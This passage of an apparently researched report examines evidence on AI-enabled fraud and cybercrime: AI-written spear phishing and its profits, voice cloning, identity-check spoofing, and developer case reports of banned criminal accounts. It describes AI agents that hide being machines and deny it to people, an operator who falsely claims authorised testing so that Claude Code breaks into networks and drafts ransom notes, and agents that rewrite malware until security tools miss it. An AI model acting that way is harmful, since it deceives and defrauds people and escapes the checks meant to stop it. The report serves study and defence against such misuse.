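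The survey is more useful for comparing levels of detail, because each participant judged all four. Stated clicks rose by a factor of about 1.35 from the lowest level to the highest. Real clicks at the German university rose by a factor of about 1.8, but the two studies used different messages and different people, so this doesn't mean that surveys understate the effect. Both increases were much smaller than the more than fourfold difference that Heiding and colleagues found between their AI emails and adapted spam.

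Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, asked people to judge messages without telling them that the study was about AI-written phishing. They collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram profiles and had five language models write nearly 18,000 emails based on them. They randomly assigned 70 people to rate either AI-written phishing emails or real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Both groups also saw harmless emails from the archive of the energy company Enron.

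On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The AI emails seemed slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones, which the same group rated at 3.11.

The comparison favours the AI in at least one respect, because the database contains only emails that somebody reported and may lack the most convincing real phishing. The raters also weren't the people whose profiles the models had used, so they could see that a message looked personal but not whether its details were right. They would have missed the wrong details that gave messages away in the survey of workers.

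Good writing also explains part of the gap. AI judges found natural language in nearly all the AI emails but in only 51% of the real phishing emails. Personal details probably mattered too, because among the 35 AI emails that people rated, the more personal ones tended to seem less suspicious.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also looked at how much data the models needed. After about five posts, further posts from a profile added much less new information, and 10 to 15 posts were enough to write an email. Most emails used only one or two real facts about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model made up most of the rest. This may help explain why long profiles helped the German attackers so little.

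### What automation does to an attacker's profit

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what their results would be worth to a criminal. Expected revenue from one email is the chance of a click times the chance that a click leads to a payment times the size of the payment. The costs are the attacker's time, valued at the wage he could earn elsewhere, and a few cents for computing and web addresses.

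The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), assumes in its middle estimate that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment of $136. A human expert working alone sends two emails an hour. If he could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, phishing leaves him $1.20 an hour better off. With the AI tool, he sends 60 emails an hour and makes $98 an hour. The click rate is almost exactly the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the time he saves.

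Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI increases profit by up to 50 times for large campaigns. Small changes in assumptions can change this multiple a lot because the expert's profit is so close to zero. In the case above, the increase is about 80 times. At US wages, the expert loses $31 an hour while the AI user gains $66, so the increase can't be expressed as a multiple.

The profits also depend on a 54% click rate among people who had signed up for a study. If the click rate were the 10% that Czybik and colleagues found, and nothing else changed, the AI user on the global average wage would make about $14 an hour instead of $98. A user on US wages would lose about $18 an hour. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a criminal would need to write to 9,878 people to recover the $16,120 cost of building the tool. At a 10% click rate, the number of people rises to about 69,000. Automated phishing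 could still be profitable, but mainly for people with few other ways to earn money or with very long lists of targets.

Nobody measured the other two inputs. The $136 is an industry estimate, and the 2.35% is the rate at which clicks lead to purchases in legitimate online marketing. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may be different for crime and that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money. They also warn that the large profits may not last once people adapt. Herley and Florêncio's argument about overfishing also applies, since phishers who buy the same tool are after the same victims.

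Better filters could reduce the profits further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, identified all 51 of the AI emails that Heiding and colleagues sent, at a cost of $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails checked. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. A rate that high would make the filter unusable in an office.

### Public and stolen data

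None of these experiments used breached data. Heiding et al. and Czybik et al. gathered personal details from the web, Pourabbas Vafa et al. took them from Instagram, and Francia et al. asked the participants. The closest substitute is *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails on about 9,000 employees of a large public university. Lateral phishing emails appear to come from inside the victim's own organisation, as they might after a break-in. According to Czybik et al., the AI's emails could match the human ones but were not tailored to individual recipients, so the test doesn't show what stolen data about each employee would add.

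*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, 2020) analysed more than 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users. People whose details had appeared in another company's data breach had over five times the odds of receiving phishing or malware. Some of that difference may arise because people who have used the same address on many websites for years are more likely both to appear in a breach and to end up on spammers' lists. The study also predates AI-written phishing and measured who received attacks, not who fell for them. Still, it suggests that criminals can use stolen data to decide where to send their messages, a use that the experiments leave out.

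Public data is a strong alternative to stolen data for writing phishing messages. Czybik and colleagues paid less than three cents per person to search the web, build a profile and write the email. Stolen data strengthens the link between data theft and phishing only as far as it improves on public data.

The survey of US workers gives a rough idea of how much private details could help a phisher. A name, employer and job title are often public, but a coworker's name and a current project are more likely to be found in private emails. Adding those private details and job responsibilities to a message raised the rate at which workers said they would click from 36.4% to 43.0%, a factor of about 1.2. If real clicks rose by the same factor from the 10.4% at the German university, 10,000 emails would produce about 190 more clicks. Under the middle assumptions of Heiding and colleagues, those clicks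 would be worth about $600, or six cents per email.

This estimate combines three studies that weren't designed to fit together, and it could be far too low. A login to a company's payment system may be worth thousands of times more than $136. Some stolen details also aren't available publicly, such as what someone ordered from a furniture shop last week, and a customer who sees the right order number may take it as proof that the message is real. Criminals can profile victims from infostealer logs, which contain far more than a job title. They can also use a few private facts to open a long conversation that builds trust, whereas these experiments tested single emails.

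To convert these results into a link strength for the model, researchers would also need to know how much harm the original theft caused and what share of stolen records phishers use. AI may have its largest effect on that share. The researcher in Germany took seven minutes per email. At that pace, writing to 100,000 people in a stolen database would take almost 12,000 hours, so a thief working by hand would pick a few promising victims and ignore the rest. With AI, at three cents per email, he could write to all of them for $3,000. The AI's emails got fewer than half as many clicks as the researcher's, but most of those 100,000 people would never have received a personalized email from a human scammer.

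## Experiments on trust, cloned voices and forged identities

A criminal with a false identity may want to fool a person, pass an identity check or use a bank account, and succeeding at one doesn't guarantee succeeding at the others. A cloned voice that convinces a grandmother may fail against a bank's software. An account opened with a forged passport is little use if the bank freezes it before the stolen money arrives. Most experiments test whether a fake fools people. Fewer test identity checks, and researchers have good reasons not to test the third aim by opening real bank accounts under false names.

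### Who does the talking in a romance scam

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which someone befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in such operations, mostly in compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 held more senior or specialist roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

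The insiders said the work was strictly divided. Low-level workers contact strangers from social media accounts registered with bought identities, drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical, and follow scripts to win the trust of the rest. They then hand each victim to a senior colleague, who gets the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting strangers and winning their trust. Gressel and colleagues present this single division's figure as the share of scam labour that AI could readily take over.

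From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period said that their operation used ChatGPT every day to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Operations also routinely used face-swapping software for the short video calls that reassure doubtful victims. Nobody described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model, but this may change as model prices fall.

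If AI took over everything that the 87% do, and the gang could retrain all 300 staff for the remaining jobs, it could run almost eight times as many scams. But the insiders consistently said that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the final stage. A gang that cannot find more of them would win the trust of more victims than its staff could rob.

### A week-long test of trust

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust. They told volunteers from a university community that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted by text with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that hid what it was. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew,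 leaving 22.

These 22 trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007, so a gap this wide would be unlikely if they trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. For reliability, it was small enough that chance could explain it. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several who suspected it was a machine accepted its denials. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, but it also suggests that participants could have noticed the clues earlier if they had thought to look for them.

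On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Because each person dealt with both partners, its significance depends on how many people complied with both requests. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, the p-value is about 0.03. If even one of them refused the AI, it rises to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game.

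Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than sending someone your savings, so the 46% is weak evidence of how many people would have paid. The human partners were not scammers, and Gressel and colleagues expect that people with months of practice, working under threat, would do better. The study therefore doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than a real scammer, but a gang would only need an AI that did the job almost as well for less money. A more serious limitation is that the participants had agreed to keep talking, so the study didn't test the start of the scam, when most strangers stop replying.

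The same study gives a small example of how separate scoring can fail. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money, and ran them through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, and every flag was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. In the same test, Meta's filter caught 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats. The messages in a romance scam are kind and supportive until the scammer uses the trust they have built, so a filter that judges each message by itself has almost nothing to detect.

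### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

A scammer who poses as a victim's grandson has to sound both human and like the grandson. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested clones of 220 speakers for both. They asked 304 people whether two clips came from the same speaker and another 300 whether a single clip was real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether clones of 40 speakers sounded human, then repeated the test with a new group. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) used the voices of 100 public figures and collected almost 125,000 judgements of whether two clips came from the same speaker.

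| Study | Listeners | Question | "Yes" for clones | "Yes" for real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same speaker? | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same speaker? | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Human? | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Human? | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues (repeat) | 50 | Human? | 70% | 72% |

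The two studies' results on speaker identity are closer than they look. Tang and Groh took their real clips from different interviews and podcasts, and one person can sound quite different from one day to the next, so listeners often failed to match even genuine recordings. In both studies, listeners matched a clone to its source roughly 85% as often as they matched real recordings of the same person. Tang and Groh's listeners mistook two different people for the same speaker much less often, in 26% of judgements.

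The studies differ more on whether clones sound human. Barrington and colleagues' listeners spotted 61% of the clones, while Lavan and colleagues' could barely tell clones from people. Both teams used the same company's cloning service, but Lavan and colleagues gave it about four minutes of each speaker, far more than the two short clips Barrington and colleagues supplied. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings. Neither team tested whether longer samples make better clones, but if they do, a thief who stole someone's voice messages could use them to make a more convincing clone.

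Cloning a real speaker also seems to help a voice sound human. Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study judged generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, to be human only about 40% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) found generic voices more convincing in short scam calls, where 22 listeners identified only 37.5% of clips correctly, worse than guessing. But the test used only two AI voices and two human ones, and the humans were reading from a script, which may have made them sound artificial.

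None of these experiments puts listeners in the position of the grandmother, who knows her grandson's voice well. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, listeners didn't recognise the public figure they were hearing. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer with staged calls in which a cloned voice of a relative or friend seemed to come from that person's own number. The 14 participants, in seven pairs, found the combination highly persuasive and saw no immediate defence except a codeword agreed in advance. The sample is too small for a reliable success rate, and the trusted number may have contributed as much as the voice to the calls' persuasiveness.

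Cloned voices may also make people doubt genuine ones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people judge clips as real or fake in an online game, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in 2021, even though the newer fakes came from 138 systems, many of them far more advanced. But they recognised only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of recorded speech.

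The game itself may have caused some of that suspicion. Lavan and colleagues played the same human recordings to two groups. Listeners who heard them mixed with generic AI voices called 81% of them human, while those who heard them mixed with clones called 62% human. Better fakes in a test can therefore make listeners doubt the real voices, regardless of how much they trust voices outside it. The later game also used some newer collections of real speech, so the real voices differed between the two games.

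Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time, but 84% of the time on fakes from one of the most common kinds of open-source system. They warn that such detectors often perform poorly on voices from systems they weren't trained on.

### Documents and faces at the identity check

A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a photo of an identity document and a live picture or video of the customer. Its software checks that the document is genuine, that the face matches it, and that a live person is in front of the camera (a liveness check). The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals attacking all three checks together. They prepare a stolen or AI-generated document, make a face-swapped video to match it, and substitute the video for the camera's input.

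The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems for each part of an identity check in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, and document checks did worst. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. The best system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to its maker, Microblink, in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*. The fakes came from a government laboratory, so the results may not hold for AI-made documents.

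Face matching went better, with 10 of 16 systems meeting all the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But matching mainly stops a thief who presents somebody else's card with his own face, and it offers little protection against a forger who puts the same invented face in both the document and the video.

The remaining check is liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six systems that ask the customer to do something and 12 that only analyse the picture. Three of the six kept successful attacks within the department's limit, and one of those stopped every attack. Only one of the other 12 met the limit, letting 1.7% of attacks through. All of these were presentation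 attacks, in which the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo or a screen. The tests did not cover video fed directly into the software, so a system that did well in them can still be open to that method, which the World Economic Forum describes.

In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested that method. Six volunteers completed 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with their face replaced by one of two publicly available face-swapping programs. In each session the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then followed random instructions, such as turning the head. The researchers measured how often their detector gave an attack a higher suspicion score than a genuine session. It did so in 87.8% of comparisons when people sat still, and asking them to move raised this to 98.8% with the same detector.

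The detector did worse against one of the programs when volunteers followed the instruction to cover part of their face than when they sat still, probably because the researchers had set up that program to work with hands in front of the face. Firc and colleagues recommend retesting the instructions as attack tools change.

Their complete system missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and turned away four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few attacks tested, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. The researchers also discarded an unrecorded number of sessions that ran out of time, and these may have been disproportionately attacks, which tended to be slower. Even a 2.8% miss rate matters if criminals can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, 25 attempts would give a criminal a better-than-even chance of getting through at least once.

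Checks have probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which a face animated from a single photograph could get past typical commercial liveness checks. A European standard for identity verification now requires independent testing against injected video. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round of the American tests, four systems stopped every attack while another had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts. In both rounds the best systems were very good and the worst were poor, so a criminal's chances depend heavily on which bank he targets.

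### From a passed check to a usable account

A false applicant has to pass both the document check and the face check. Suppose a bank uses one of the weaker American document systems, which accepted 13.8% of fakes, with a face check that misses 2.8% of attacks. If the two checks' errors are independent, about four in every 1,000 false applicants pass both. With the best document system, the figure is about one in 4,000. In either case, an AI tool that doubled the chance of passing each check would let through four times as many false applicants. Testing each check separately would not reveal this fourfold increase.

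Checks can also cause problems by rejecting honest people. In *How identity fraud is changing in the age of AI*, Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin, who work for the verification company Sumsub, put fraud at 2.2% of identity checks in 2025. If 10,000 people applied to a bank and 2.2% of them were fraudsters, a system with the error rates that Firc and colleagues found would let in about six of the 220 fraudsters and turn away almost 1,100 honest customers. The bank would need another way to let those customers in, such as a video call with an employee, and fraudsters could try that route too.

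AI-assisted forgeries made up 2% of the fake documents that Sumsub identified in 2025, compared with none the year before. This suggests that most forgers still don't use AI, but the figure leaves out any forgeries good enough to escape detection.

None of these tests checked whether a false customer could then use an account. To receive and pass on stolen money, the account has to stay open after the bank has seen its first payments and the device used to access it. Takeovers of existing accounts are no better studied. Tang and Groh suggest that a typical voice-authentication system would probably accept many clones, including some that a human listener would reject, but they didn't test clones against one. Banks could find out whether false customers can use accounts by letting testers apply with generated identities and counting how many can still move money a month later.

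## Case reports of operations that combine several kinds of misuse

The experiments described so far each tested one step, such as a click or an identity check, so they can't show whether criminals use the result of one step in the next. AI developers can see some of this, because some criminals use accounts on their services. The developers investigate these accounts, ban them and publish part of what they find.

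In the cases below, a link between two kinds of misuse counts as observed only if investigators report that someone used the output of one in the other. Plans don't count, and neither does an investigator's remark that stolen data could be useful later.

### An extortion operation and its unused plans

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an operation that the company labels GTG-2002. One criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run programs, to break into organisations, copy their files and demand money to keep them private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

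The operator falsely told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, helped collect passwords inside victims' networks, and copied out bank details, patient records and social security numbers. The operator set the general approach but left many decisions to the model, such as which data to take.

The operator then had Claude use the stolen files to analyse each victim's finances, decide how much to ask for, and write a ransom note that quoted the victim's own figures and the regulations of its industry. The demands in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, although Anthropic mentions demands above $500,000 in its summary of the case.

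In this case, data theft aided extortion, and AI probably strengthened that link, because one person would struggle to read the accounts of 17 organisations in a month. A test of whether Claude can break into a network would not measure that help. But Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim paid, so it is unclear whether the tailored notes earned more than a standard threat would have.

Claude also wrote "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money from the same files. The operator could sell them to other criminals or threaten individuals who appeared in the files, such as an organisation's major donors. One plan was to demand payment from the organisation first and sell the data if it refused. Anthropic reports these only as options. If the operator had followed them all, the result would have been a cascade, with one theft leading to several further crimes, rather than a feedback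 loop.

The operator moved from one victim to the next, which would be a loop only if earlier break-ins helped make later ones possible. Nothing in the published account suggests that the money or data from the first 16 break-ins made the seventeenth possible.

### Fraud services with no known trade between them

The same report covers four fraud cases, which Anthropic presents as parts of an "end-to-end fraud supply chain".

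In one case, a member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to analyse infostealer logs. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited, ranked them by number of visits and built a profile of the victim's habits. Anthropic argues that this allows better targeting of later attacks, but its account of the case describes no such attacks.

A Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards. The software rotated between three card-checking services so the shop could keep working if one failed. The shop already linked stolen data to a criminal market, although Anthropic doesn't report what the buyers did with the cards.

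The third case is a bot on the messaging service Telegram that used several companies' models to write romance-scam messages and improve profile pictures. It advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" (high emotional intelligence). The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, who were its customers rather than the people they were trying to deceive. It is unknown how many customers took money from anyone.

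Anthropic also reports that someone used Claude to launch a working synthetic-identity service. Its description of the service repeats the text about the card shop, so it gives no reliable information about how the service worked, how large it was or who bought from it.

Anthropic reports no dealings between the four operators, so the cases show AI in use at several stages of fraud but not that one operator supplied another. They fit the specialisation that Sundriyal and colleagues found on Dread. If one specialist did sell to another, a developer who could see only the seller's account would usually miss the sale.

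In the report's ransomware case, a seller in Britain who seemed unable to write such software without Claude offered packages for $400 to $1,200. This made ransomware available to people who couldn't have written it themselves, but here too Anthropic describes no attack by a buyer.

### When stolen data leads to more theft

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has stronger evidence of links between kinds of misuse, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One, GTG-20006, was a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

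The group broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it tried to trick them into installing malware. It combined guest records from the hotels' systems with data from the guests' own devices to decide whom to target next. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft published its own account of the hotel method in July 2026, so Anthropic isn't the only source for it.

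This link could lead from one data theft to another. It would form a feedback loop only if the group stole something from the people it found this way and couldn't have found them otherwise. Anthropic doesn't report how many people the group chose from the hotel data or what happened to them. The group already knew what kind of person it wanted, so it may have learned from the records only where some of those people were staying.

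Anthropic also warns that attackers like this can "close the loop", referring to how the group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until they no longer did. This loop runs within one channel rather than between channels, but it still matters for linked misuse because an attacker may soon restore a link that a defender has weakened by detecting malware.

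Another set of cases, GTG-50014, involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for passwords and access keys. He used these, along with keys stolen from programmers, to get into most of the organisations he is known to have breached. He also ran a shop for stolen payment cards and a searchable service that combined data from several French breaches, including about 400,000 telecom customers' records with bank account numbers. So at least one person used AI for several kinds of misuse, although it isn't clear how much of the shop's stock came from his own break-ins.

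A different affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which work much like session cookies, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. According to Anthropic, such attackers often use data from a software provider to get into its customers' systems and then demand money.

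When that happens, data theft leads directly to more data theft, the shortest possible feedback loop. The first round can be very large, but the next is likely to be much smaller. A software provider may hold keys to the systems of 200 companies, while a typical customer, such as a shop or a school, holds few or none. An assessor who took 200 as the strength of the link would badly overestimate how far the thefts could spread. Some affiliates also used AI access keys stolen from their victims to run later attacks.

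Google has reported similar cases. In one, described in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then set up AI agents that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed their own technical problems without an operator. The attacker could use some of those credentials to break into another organisation's cloud and repeat the process.

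Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) follows stolen data from one group of criminals to another. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for hiding a credential stealer in widely used software, including a tool that connects programs to AI models. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Google's incident-response staff worked with affected organisations. This is the clearest transfer between separate groups in any of these cases. The case is evidence of a link but not of uplift, because Google describes attacks on AI software rather than attacks that TeamPCP carried out with AI.

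Stolen data can also cause harm without being sold. A French-speaking activist, tracked as GTG-50029, broke into at least 14 organisations connected to European politics. He merged the stolen data with data from older breaches, including national health identifiers, and published a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The service held tens of millions of rows, and he built it by himself using AI. Each old breach became more harmful because he could match its records with the others.

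### Scams that combine people, models and false identities

An app studio in China ran GTG-15001, the largest scam operation in Anthropic's 2026 report. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

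The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media. This made the apps look genuine. Users had to buy in-app coins when they ran out of messages and matches.

The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to 2025 described no AI that built trust with victims on its own. In the dating apps, AI did most of the trust-building. But the studio sold conversation in small amounts, so it didn't need the skilled scammers who handle the final stage of a romance scam. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the apps made or how the studio spent it.

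The case is good evidence that separate scoring can miss harm. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single conversation. A small model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures. A company that tested only its own model's task could easily have concluded that the task was harmless.

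The same report describes a way around identity checks that the laboratory tests didn't cover. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, lured people to imitation verification pages, where they completed a genuine identity check. The criminal then captured the verified session and used it to access the service as the victim. The face and the document were both real, so better detection of fakes wouldn't have helped. GTG-50020 also used automated sign-ups to collect verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, and kept them for later operations that Anthropic doesn't describe.

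OpenAI's cases more often involve several scams run by the same people. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its workers used some dating personas to win a target's trust before introducing a fake investment in cryptocurrency or gold. They also made images of forged passports and legal notices. Separate tallies of romance and investment scams could therefore count the same loss twice.

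OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, also run from Cambodia, that used an AI chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent Indonesian men to a Telegram conversation run by staff and AI, where the men had to pay for a series of "tasks". The staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing how much they still hoped to take from each victim. OpenAI considers targeted advertising a key reason people responded, so better AI writing may have added relatively little.

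Another group in that report posed as at least six law firms and claimed to recover money for fraud victims. It asked for fees in advance and recovered nothing. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings.

This fake recovery service depended on earlier scams, since only people who had lost money would want it. The scammers didn't need to buy a list of victims, because victims responded to their advertisements. This is still a link in the linear model, because more investment fraud means more customers for fake lawyers, but police couldn't break that link by shutting down the trade in stolen data.

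The cases differ a great deal in how much of each link investigators saw:

| Operation | Observed link | Planned or unconfirmed | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Stolen files shaped ransom demands | Selling the files, extorting individuals | None reported |
| Infostealer-log profiler | Stolen logs became victim profiles | Attacks based on the profiles | None reported |
| Card shop | Stolen cards went on sale | Buyers' use of the cards | None reported |
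| Romance-scam bot | Bot supplied messages to scammers | Money taken from victims | None reported |
| Synthetic-identity service | None described | Use of the identities | None reported |
| GTG-20006 | Hotel data guided further targeting | Theft from the people chosen | Possible |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Stolen credentials opened the way to further thefts | Further rounds from customers' data | One round |
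| Google's cloud case | Hijacked cloud led to credential theft | Use of the credentials | Possible |
| TeamPCP | Credentials reached extortion groups | Money returning to TeamPCP's attacks | None reported |
| GTG-50029 | Old and new breaches fed a search service | Harassment of the people listed | None reported |
| GTG-15001 | False personas drew people into paid chat | Takings spent on more personas | None reported |
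| GTG-50020 | Captured identity checks opened accounts | Use of stockpiled accounts | None reported |
| Cambodian scam network | Dating personas led to fake investments | Use of the takings | None reported |
| Fake dating agency | Chatbot passed targets to staff who took payments | Takings spent on more advertising | None reported |
| Fake law firms | Earlier fraud created customers | Repeated fraud against the same people | None reported |

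Most of the observed links are transfers of data, identities or trust. Transfers of money are mainly in the "unconfirmed" column, because an AI developer can see a scammer ask for a payment but can't see the bank account that receives it.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what criminals usually do with AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted nearly 14,000 recorded actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

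Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67%) used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. AI therefore helped mainly with preparation, and that help adds little if the later stages are what limit attackers.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The study also found a shift towards work inside victims' networks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so a change in how much detail investigators recorded could affect the result.

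The study partly supports the idea that scoring techniques separately misses some of the risk. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The operator of an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to software that let Claude carry out and connect many stages of the attack with little human direction.

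This explanation covers one exceptional case and comes from the company that also assigned the score. The stages Claude connected were all part of breaking into networks and taking data. The study leaves out scams and identity fraud, so it can't show whether AI makes it easier to turn stolen data into a false identity or a false identity into money.

Anthropic's 2026 report suggests that people still manage many of those transitions. Even in highly automated operations, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing what the AI had stolen and deciding how to profit from it. If so, AI has sped up work within each channel more than movement between channels.

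### What developers can't see

Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Such a report is much more likely to include someone who steals data, sells cards and builds a search engine for breaches than someone who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email. The number of published operations that cross several channels is therefore almost no evidence of how common they are. Companies may also prefer to publish cases they disrupted.

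Case reports often lack evidence of what criminals did after using a chatbot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that a Chinese-linked group used Google's Gemini model to research particular people, including some in Pakistan. Google saw no direct targeting as a result, but the group's campaign soon included similar targets in Pakistan. The research may have led to the attacks, or the group may have already chosen its targets and used Gemini to learn more about them.

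Criminals' inputs can also be false. OpenAI's main evidence about the fake dating agency was the scammers' inputs, which suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify those figures, and scam workers who report to a supervisor have reasons to exaggerate. The first lead on the Cambodian network came from WhatsApp, which suggests that one company can miss a lot on its own.

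Bans also shorten the time in which an operation can be observed. A feedback loop is visible only after at least one full round, and money from one scam may take months to fund another. Anthropic's figures for the dating apps cover two weeks, and those for GTG-2002 cover a month. An operation that would have reinvested its takings could look the same as one that wouldn't, so the lack of reported loops is only weak evidence that they are rare.

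The cases are weaker still as evidence of uplift, because nobody can observe the same criminals carrying out the same operation without AI. The best substitute would be to compare them with similar groups that don't use AI, but an AI developer's records don't include those groups. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so some of its affiliates' breaches would probably have happened without AI, though perhaps more slowly and against fewer organisations.

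## Case reports of stolen AI access used for further attacks

The best-documented candidate for a feedback loop involves stolen AI access, where criminals copy a company's API key during a break-in and then use it to help attack someone else. It is probably the best documented because of what AI developers can observe. They rarely see what scammers do with their money, but they do see which key or account each request to their models came from, so they may be able to follow a stolen key from one victim to the next.

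### What a stolen key is worth

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key or use it for his own work at the owner's expense, and whatever he does with it looks like the owner's activity.

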